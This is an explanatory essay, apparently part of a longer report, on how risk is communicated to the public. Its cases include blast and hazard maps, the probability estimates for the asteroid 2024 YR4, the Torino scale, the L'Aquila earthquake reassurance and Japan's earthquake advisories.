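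The evidence on understanding is more favourable. In 2009 Carmen Keller, Michael Siegrist and Vivianne Visschers tested a "risk ladder", a scale with low risks at the bottom and high ones at the top, on 257 members of the Swiss public. The ladder showed levels of radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses, and one version also gave the number of cigarettes that would be equally dangerous. People who saw the cigarette comparison generally distinguished low, medium and high levels of radon. Without it, people who were poor with numbers had much more trouble. Radon and smoking both cause lung cancer, so the comparison would fall in the manual's fourth rank.

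The ladder compares risks to one person. Nugent and colleagues' asteroid study instead compared the chance of an impact anywhere on Earth with one person's chance of being struck by lightning, and journalists misread the study.

A correct comparison of risks may still not tell people what to do. In *The psychological power of nuclear weapons*, Wellerstein (2016) cites the statistic that Americans are 75 times more likely to die from lightning than from a shark, and asks whether they should worry less about sharks or more about lightning. He points out that someone who never swims in the sea has no reason to think about sharks.

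### Where people think the danger stops

Hurricane forecasts provide the most thorough evidence on how people read boundaries drawn around a danger. The US National Hurricane Center publishes a cone that widens along the storm's expected path, drawn so that the storm's centre will leave it about one time in three. Even when the centre stays inside, wind and flooding can reach far outside the cone.

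In August 2004 the center line of Hurricane Charley's forecast cone pointed towards Tampa, Florida. The storm turned and struck the coast well to the south, still inside the cone. Kenneth Broad and colleagues studied the forecasts and how people had read them, and found that many had focused on the line and ignored the rest of the cone.

People also mistake the cone on a hurricane forecast map for the storm itself. Lace Padilla, Ian Ruginski and Sarah Creem-Regehr showed in 2017 that viewers may think the hurricane is growing because the cone widens, when the widening only means that the forecast becomes less certain. They also tested a map with many thin lines, each showing a path the storm could take. People who saw it judged the spread of possibilities better, and few thought the storm was growing. But if a line happened to run through a particular town, viewers overestimated the danger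 to that town.

Readers do not necessarily think everyone outside a boundary is safe. Hao-Che Wu, Michael Lindell and colleagues asked 162 students to judge the chance that imaginary hurricanes would strike each of eight sectors around the Gulf of Mexico. The students gave the highest chance to the sector the storm was heading for, but they gave the others more than zero. Whether they saw a line, a cone or both made no appreciable difference.

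Lindell and colleagues found much the same with tornado warnings, which American forecasters issue as a polygon on a map. The researchers showed 155 people 15 invented warnings with no explanation of the polygon. People sensibly thought a tornado was most likely to strike at the centre, less likely just inside the edge, even less likely just outside it, and least likely further away.

Readers seem to misjudge risk more often when a line on a map marks a category, such as a state. In 2010 Arul Mishra and Himanshu Mishra found that people felt safer from a disaster in a neighbouring state than from one equally far away in their own. A heavier border line on the map strengthened the effect, although a state border doesn't stop an earthquake or a leak of radioactive waste.

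Official flood maps divide land into areas inside and outside the floodplain. In the United States, land behind a levee certified to hold back a "100-year flood", one with a 1 percent chance of happening each year, counts as outside. Jessica Ludy and Matt Kondolf surveyed residents of a new housing development behind levees in Stockton, California, where some of the surrounding land is below sea level. Seventy percent of the respondents had a university degree, but they still did not understand that their homes could flood. The map may not be the only cause, since nobody was obliged to warn the residents, but that was also because their homes counted as outside the floodplain.

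Colour can have the same effect as a border. Mary Anne Thompson, Jan Lindsay and J. C. Gaillard showed maps of volcanic hazard to scientists and officials in New Zealand in 2015. When the colours ran from red to yellow, people saw a hazard that declined with distance. When the scale continued into blue, they tended to divide the map into places with a hazard and places without one. The researchers also found that contour lines helped people read values accurately and left them less uncertain, so removing every line would make a map harder to read accurately.

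A blast ring marks the edge of a category such as "5 psi", although the blast weakens smoothly with distance. NUKEMAP's death rates also drop abruptly at the ring, so a visitor can understand the model correctly and still wrongly conclude that the danger from a real explosion drops sharply there.

### Do blast maps change anyone's mind?

No published experiment appears to have tested what people learn from NUKEMAP or a similar tool, or whether it changes their views on nuclear weapons.

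Kause, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons*, found 256 relevant articles published between 1987 and January 2024. One cluster of research covers fear of nuclear war, often among children and teenagers, and dates mostly from the end of the Cold War. The other covers public approval of nuclear strikes and nuclear policy. The themes and theories that Kause and colleagues list do not include maps or other visual displays. Only two articles used a validated scale to measure people's knowledge of nuclear weapons. The researchers add that the usual method for finding out what people need to know about a risk has been applied to health, terrorism and climate change, but not yet to nuclear weapons.

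Wellerstein's own evidence is feedback from users. By 2016 about 10,000 people used his site on an ordinary day, and he wrote that they were generally surprised by what nuclear explosions can and can't do. That is believable, but people who write to him are not typical users, and their feedback cannot show what they would have thought after reading a paragraph of text instead.

The experiments closest to a test of nuclear blast maps used text and infographics. The War Prevention Initiative summarises two survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, in which vivid information about the consequences lowered support for using nuclear weapons. IFLScience describes a survey in the United States and Britain in which half of the participants saw infographics on nuclear winter, including an estimate that a war between the United States and Russia would kill over five billion people.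 All participants then read fictional news reports of a nuclear attack. Among those who had seen the infographics, support for retaliating was 16 percent lower in the United States and 13 percent lower in Britain.

Faber, in *Findings From An Educational Survey About Nuclear Disarmament*, describes a smaller randomised survey, run in summer 2026 for the Ikeda Center, a peace organisation in Massachusetts. Some of the 172 respondents first read about the history and human cost of nuclear weapons, some read about today's arsenals, and some read nothing. Their opinions on nuclear policy hardly differed. With fewer than 60 people in each group, the survey could have detected only large effects. Faber recruited through university mailing lists and a stall in Harvard Square, and many respondents already favoured a promise never to use nuclear weapons first, so reading could not have raised their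 support much.

Together, these results make it likely that explicit information about human consequences can slightly reduce support for nuclear strikes, at least for the few minutes a survey lasts. A ring map differs in that it shows distances and a casualty total but no injured people. Slovic and colleagues also gave respondents a total, and a twentyfold difference in it changed their answers by a few points.

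The site could easily run the missing experiment by randomly assigning one ordinary day's 10,000 visitors to a ring map, a map with blurred edges or a written description. Each group would have over 3,000 people, enough to detect a difference of two or three percentage points in how many could say, for example, whether their own home would still be standing.

### What to print beside a blast map

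Until someone does that, advice on captions has to come from research on other hazards. OTA's 1 Mt explosion on the ground in Detroit is a convenient example.

The caption should describe what happens on both sides of a ring. At Detroit's 5 psi ring, 4.3 km from the explosion, an ordinary house is likely to collapse, and a house slightly further out is not much safer. People nearly 12 km away could still be cut by flying glass. Gradual shading from the centre outwards would probably convey this better than separate rings, with a few labelled contours for people who need to read off a value. The outermost colour should be a pale version of the others rather than blue, which suggests safety.

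A toll needs a range and a comparison of similar size. "220,000 dead" could be followed by the 1.3 million people who live within 12 km, the 350,000 who might die if the bomb fell during working hours, and the 24 injured people for every hospital bed. The toll should be given as both a number and a share, because the experiments with refugee camps show that people given only a share will judge by it. The ring of a much larger bomb is a poor comparison, given how Slovic and colleagues' respondents reacted to a choice between two strikes, though it is useful to someone who wants to understand yield.

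The probability is the hardest item to supply, and blast maps nearly always lack it. A caption can at least say that the map assumes the explosion happens. Where an estimate exists, it should refer to the event on the map and to a stated period. In March 2022, Samotsvety forecast a chance of about 1 in 8,000 that central London would be hit within a month. Rodriguez's estimate of 0.38 percent a year for a war between the United States and Russia comes to about 11 percent over 30 years, but that is the chance of a war, so it would be wrong to print it under a map of one city. Either figure should appear with the range of expert opinion, which in Samotsvety's case ran from practically zero to several times the published value.

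It is also worth including a line of advice under a map. When American researchers tested messages about preparing for a nuclear attack, people who saw any of the messages remembered the recommended action better and felt more confident about taking it, and infographics worked best. Under a map of Detroit, the useful advice would be to keep away from windows after a flash and then stay indoors to avoid fallout, which a newspaper's screenshot may not show because NUKEMAP draws it only when the user asks for it.

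## Announcing a small chance of disaster

In early 2025, astronomers published almost daily estimates of the chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth. The estimates rose for nearly two months and then fell sharply within a week, while newspapers around the world reported on them.

### The rise and fall of 2024 YR4

A NASA-funded telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after it had passed the Earth. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, the European Space Agency (ESA) and an Italian service called NEODyS, which calculate impact probabilities independently, all found a small chance that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. Most of the figures below come from *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a review of the episode for NASA. The last comes from *Final Notification* (2025), the all-clear from the International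 Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN).

| Date | Chance of hitting the Earth (NASA) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 27 December 2024 | About 0.05 percent | Discovery |
| 21 January 2025 | 0.55 percent | ESA's figure is nearly twice as high |
| 27 January | 1.2 percent | All three groups pass 1 percent |
| 18 February | 3.1 percent | Peak |
| 24 February | 0.004 percent (1 in 26,000) | All-clear |

Astronomers learned more about the asteroid's path during those weeks, but the path itself hardly changed. A small error in an asteroid's measured speed becomes a large error in its predicted position eight years later, so the calculation gives a long, thin region of space where the asteroid could be on that day. The impact probability is roughly the share of that region that the Earth covers. New observations shrink the region, so the probability rises as long as the Earth is still inside it.

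Suppose the region is a strip 1.3 million km long and the asteroid is equally likely to be anywhere along it. The Earth is about 13,000 km across, so it covers 1 percent of the strip. If better observations halve the strip and the Earth is still inside, the probability of impact rises to 2 percent, and if the same thing happens again, it rises to 4 percent. If the next observations leave a strip that misses the Earth, the probability falls to zero. In a real calculation the asteroid is more likely to be near the middle of the region than near its ends, so the probability starts to fall as the Earth nears the edge. According to Popular Science's *How do scientists calculate the probability that an asteroid could hit Earth?* (2025), it fell from 3.1 to 1.5 percent in a single day.

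Most newly found asteroids with some chance of hitting the Earth are ruled out within days, because the region they might pass through no longer includes the planet. The public hears about the few whose probability of impact keeps rising.

Officials could say that the figure would probably fall, but could not promise it. If a probability of 3.1 percent is well calculated, about 97 of every 100 asteroids that reach it will miss, and their figures will fall to zero, while the other three will rise to 100 percent. By the same reasoning, a figure of 1.5 percent has at most a 7.5 percent chance (1.5 ÷ 20) of ever reaching 20 percent. If the chance were higher, the average of the figure's possible later values would exceed 1.5 percent.

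Farnocchia (2025), the engineer who calculated NASA's figures, showed other astronomers simulated futures of this kind on 4 February in his slides, *Potential impactor 2024 YR4*. In the worst case, the probability of impact passed 20 percent. He thought it would probably drop below 0.1 percent, but saw a real possibility that a significant chance would remain when the asteroid faded from view in the spring, and astronomers would then have had to wait until 2028 to learn more.

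Something similar happened with the Moon. By June 2025 the chance that 2024 YR4 would hit it had risen to 4.3 percent, and the asteroid was too faint to track. The figure stayed there until February 2026, when the James Webb Space Telescope photographed the asteroid again. On 5 March NASA and ESA ruled out an impact. The asteroid will pass more than 20,000 km from the Moon, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026).

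Radar might have prevented the episode, because it measures an asteroid's distance directly. If the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico had not collapsed in 2020, it could have been as precise by 2 January as other telescopes were in May.

### What NASA's review found

IAWN must issue a warning when an asteroid more than 10 metres across has more than a 1 percent chance of hitting the Earth. In late January, the three groups' estimates ranged from 0.5 to 0.99 percent. The groups compared data and, according to Farnocchia, agreed that their estimates could differ slightly but should all cross 1 percent at the same time. On 29 January IAWN notified the United Nations, which told its member states the next day. This was the first such notice outside an exercise.

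Borzych, a US Air Force colonel on a fellowship at NASA's planetary defence office, interviewed 36 specialists and went through 900 emails. He judged the communication a success on the whole, because the agencies released accurate information with little delay and most news reports gave the facts without sensationalism. His verdict deserves somewhat less weight because he was reviewing the office he worked for, and he examined newspaper coverage without checking what readers understood from it.

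Journalists kept asking why the probability was changing, though NASA's specialists had expected it to. On 22 January Paul Chodas, who directs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's centre for near-Earth objects, told colleagues that it could reach 4 or 5 percent "before (hopefully) dropping to zero". ESA advised its partners to stick to known facts, avoid speculation and point out that a 1 percent chance of impact means a 99 percent chance of a miss. That is sound advice, but it doesn't prepare anyone for a 2 percent chance the following week. Publishing a forecast like Chodas's would have answered the journalists' question in advance.

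NASA also decided not to publish a map of the risk corridor, the strip of the Earth's surface where the asteroid could have fallen. Its staff thought a map would leave out the much larger region of space in which the asteroid would miss. The official notice listed the regions at risk in words instead. An amateur then put a fairly accurate corridor online, and a newspaper redrew it so that it crossed several countries that were never at risk. Smaller newspapers copied the mistake. An official map might have prevented this, though people also misread the hurricane cones that official forecasters publish.

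The Popular Science article, by a planetary defence researcher, discusses whether agencies should wait for more data before announcing a possible impact. Its subtitle mistakenly gives 3.8 percent as the peak chance of an impact on the Earth, when that figure was for the Moon. Waiting would have done little harm, since the possible impact was almost eight years away. But the three groups post their results online, and reporters would have found the number without an explanation beside it. That had happened in 2002, when a journalist found the asteroid 2002 NT7 on a NASA page and spread the story that it was on course to hit the Earth in 2019. A few more observations ruled out the impact within days.

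### The Torino scale

Astronomers had argued about openness long before 2024 YR4. Richard Binzel, a planetary scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, designed the Torino scale so that the public could tell quickly whether an asteroid mattered. A working group of the International Astronomical Union adopted it at a meeting in Turin in 1999. The scale combines the probability of an impact with its energy in a single number from 0, for no real chance of harm, to 10, for a certain global catastrophe. Levels 8 to 10 are for asteroids that are certain to hit.

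The first version of the Torino scale frightened people. Rayl (2005), in *Astronomers Revise Torino Scale Asteroid Advisory System*, explains that level 1 described events "meriting careful monitoring". To astronomers this meant that someone should keep a telescope on the asteroid, but many other people thought scientists were worried. Levels 2 to 4 described events "meriting concern". In 2005 astronomers announced a revised scale, which kept the numbers and calculations and changed only the wording. Level 1 became a routine discovery that "poses no unusual level of danger". Levels 2 to 4 now merit the attention of astronomers, and levels 3 and 4 merit public attention only if the encounter is less than ten years away.

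The hardest test of the scale came in December 2004, with an asteroid about 335 metres across, then known as 2004 MN4 and now called Apophis. Notices carried by SpaceRef first put the odds of an impact in April 2029 at about 1 in 300 and said they should not concern the public. On 24 December the odds were 1.6 percent and the rating was 4, the highest astronomers had ever given. The probability peaked at 2.7 percent. Then astronomers found the asteroid in older images, which ruled out an impact in 2029.

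Brian Marsden, who ran the international clearing house for asteroid observations, called this "silly business". He told Adler (2005), in *Impact risk scale revised*, that a useful scale has to reflect how little is known about a new orbit. He proposed dividing the time astronomers had tracked an asteroid by the time until the possible impact and ignoring any asteroid with a ratio below 0.01. For 2024 YR4, with eight years to go, astronomers would have ignored it for the first 29 days. Its estimated chance of impact passed 1 percent after 31 days, so the rule would not have stopped the official warning.

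Binzel answered that astronomers should publish what they know after a few days of checking and accept that some reporters will call every withdrawn risk a mistake. When Rayl asked whether the new wording worked better, Binzel left people to judge for themselves. The rewording responded to complaints, and neither Binzel nor his critics offered data on how readers understood either version.

2024 YR4 reached level 3, and its possible impact was less than ten years away, so it merited public attention under the revised wording.

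### Reassurance at L'Aquila

Italian officials made the opposite mistake in 2009. Small tremors had been shaking L'Aquila for months, and a laboratory technician was alarming residents with predictions of a large earthquake. On 31 March the government's Major Risks Commission, a panel of experts, met in the city. Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of the Civil Protection Department, said the tremors posed no danger. Residents also heard that the tremors were a good sign because they released energy. On 6 April an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 killed more than 300 people.

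The idea about energy was wrong. Each whole step in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so about 2,800 magnitude 4 tremors would release as much as one magnitude 6.3 earthquake. Tremors also make a larger earthquake somewhat more likely for a while, although most series of tremors end without one. Officials could truthfully have said that the danger was higher than usual but still small.

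Prosecutors argued that the reassurance had kept people indoors who would otherwise have left their houses after the tremors that night. They did not accuse the experts of failing to predict the earthquake. In October 2012 a court found De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers guilty of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Physics World reported that the judge blamed them for taking part uncritically in a "media operation". According to the journalist Julia Rosen, a wiretap suggested that the head of the department had called the meeting to calm the public. A court later acquitted him in a separate trial.

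In 2014 an appeal court cleared the six experts. It upheld the conviction of De Bernardinis, the official who had spoken to the public, but cut his sentence to two years. Italy's highest court confirmed these rulings in November 2015, as Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015) reported.

### Japan's earthquake advisories

Japan tries to tell people when the chance of a large earthquake has risen, even if it is still small, which L'Aquila's officials did not do. A government panel concluded in 2017 that nobody could predict earthquakes reliably, but that a large one briefly raises the chance of a larger one nearby. The Japan Meteorological Agency therefore issues an advisory after certain earthquakes and asks people to carry on with daily life while checking their preparations.

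It issued the first on 8 August 2024, after a magnitude 7.1 earthquake at the western end of the Nankai Trough, an undersea fault zone along Japan's southern coast. Government guidelines put the chance of an earthquake of about magnitude 8 within the following week at about 0.4 percent. Beaches closed, railways slowed or cancelled trains, and the prime minister called off a trip to Central Asia. In Kochi, one of the prefectures most at risk, guests cancelled at least 9,400 hotel bookings during the summer holidays. A hotel union there estimated the loss at about 140 million yen, or $948,000, according to Gulf Times. The week passed without a large earthquake.

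In *Effectiveness Evaluation of the Nankai Trough Earthquake Extra Information*, Ohtani and Hayashi surveyed people a few days after the advisory ended. They left out anyone who had not heard of the advisory, and analysed 2,800 answers from seven prefectures.

| What people did after the advisory | Share |
|---|---|
| Got information from television | 47.0 percent |
| Checked their stocks of food or fuel | 26.5 percent |
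| Nothing | 24.7 percent |
| Checked their emergency bag | 23.0 percent |
| Discussed an earthquake with their family | 18.9 percent |
| Bought food or fuel | 14.5 percent |
| Checked and secured furniture | 5.5 percent |
| Slept in a safer part of the home | 5.2 percent |

Few people did the last two, which cost almost nothing and could save lives in an earthquake at night. Many also misunderstood the odds. In a University of Tokyo survey during the advisory, 30 percent said they had thought a large earthquake would happen and another 45 percent expected a smaller one.

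The seismologist Manabu Hashimoto told The Japan Times (2024) that odds this low did not justify the disruption, and that people would become complacent if such advisories became routine. An expected-deaths calculation gives some support for issuing them. In the government's worst case, a Nankai earthquake kills about 300,000 people. If an advisory led people to prepare well enough to cut that toll by 1 percent, it would save 3,000 lives in such an earthquake. At a 0.4 percent chance of the earthquake, that averages 12 lives per advisory. A less severe earthquake would give a lower figure, and the 1 percent is a guess that the survey results suggest may be too high.

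A similar system covers the northern coast, where the stated odds are higher. After a magnitude 7.5 earthquake on 8 December 2025, officials gave a 1 percent chance of a magnitude 8 or larger earthquake within a week. They asked residents to sleep in their day clothes, with shoes, helmets and bags beside the bed. According to Newsday (2025), officials said people stayed calm, in contrast to the panic buying of 2024. The more specific instructions and a year's experience may have helped, but the officials were describing their own system, and there was no comparable survey to check their account. In April 2026 they issued another advisory for 182 towns and cities, and this time they also gave the normal chance for comparison, about 0.1 percent a week, according to CP24 (2026).

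No larger earthquake followed any of these three advisories. At the stated odds, the chance of that was:

0.996 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.976, or about 98 percent

The advisories were therefore not wrong. If the chance of a great earthquake after each advisory is 1 percent, it takes about 69 advisories to reach an even chance that at least one is followed by a great earthquake.

The alert of 16 October 2026 was a real error. The agency's automatic system misplaced an earthquake and put its magnitude at 9.9, setting off alarms on millions of phones. The earthquake was actually a magnitude 6.9 near Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula, according to CNA's *Japan retracts mistaken magnitude 9.9 quake alert* (2026). The agency cancelled the warning within minutes and apologised.

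### Do false alarms erode trust?

Officials fear that people who hear too many warnings will ignore the one that matters. The best evidence comes from American tornado warnings, about three quarters of which are false alarms. In a 2009 study of tornadoes between 1986 and 2004, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed more people in areas with a higher share of false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12 to 29 percent more expected deaths. They controlled for other differences between tornadoes and places, but could not show directly that people had started ignoring warnings.

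Surveys of behaviour are less worrying. JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and reported in 2019 that the actual share of false alarms in a county did not predict whether people took shelter. Respondents generally believed the warnings were more accurate than they were. In 1998 Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter published a study of South Carolina residents after two hurricanes had threatened their coast but struck North Carolina instead. They found that the false alarms had little influence on whether people evacuated.

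These answers depend on people's accounts of what they did or would do, whereas Simmons and Sutter counted deaths, so their result deserves more weight for tornadoes. That result may not apply to an asteroid notice or an earthquake advisory. People are supposed to take shelter immediately after a tornado warning, so each false alarm wastes some of their time and effort. The public did not have to do anything in response to the 2024 YR4 notice.

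Ohtani and Hayashi's survey is more relevant here, and its results are mixed. They asked the same questions in July 2023, before any advisory, and again in August 2024. Over that time, the share of people who thought an advisory meant at least an even chance of a large earthquake fell from over 60 percent to about 30 percent. The actual chance was 0.4 percent, so the later answers were more accurate, although some respondents may have adjusted their memories once they knew nothing had happened. About 74 percent wanted the advisories to continue, and 5 percent wanted them to stop.

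But people also said they would do less next time. The researchers asked what they would do at various stated probabilities, from 0.1 to 80 percent. The share who said they would take each action had dropped noticeably since 2023 for nearly every action except checking an emergency bag. Better knowledge of the odds can't explain the drop, because the researchers gave the odds in the question. It could be the start of the complacency Hashimoto feared, or people may have had less left to do, since the share who kept drinking water for emergencies had risen from 53 to 65 percent. An earthquake that killed more than 200 people on the Noto Peninsula in January 2024 may have caused part of that rise.

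Stating the probability seems to protect trust better than issuing fewer warnings. In an experiment published in 2015, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn asked volunteers to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads, using advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Slightly reducing the false alarms did not significantly change how often they followed the advice, but adding the probability of freezing improved both their compliance and their decisions. However, people can practise deciding when to salt roads, and the chances involved are far above 1 percent. Smaller chances are hard to judge without a comparison. In 2026, Japanese officials provided one by giving the normal weekly chance beside the 1 percent.

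Astronomers will soon need such comparisons more often, because two new instruments, the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile and NASA's planned NEO Surveyor space telescope, should together find about ten times as many near-Earth asteroids as current surveys do. Farnocchia calculated that warnings of a 1 percent chance of impact by an asteroid the size of 2024 YR4 should come about once every 50 years, since an asteroid that size hits about every 5,000 years and only one such warning in a hundred should end in a hit. Asteroids the size of the Chelyabinsk asteroid, which was above IAWN's 10-metre limit, hit about every 50 years. If telescopes found all of them years before impact, the same arithmetic would allow up to two such warnings a year.
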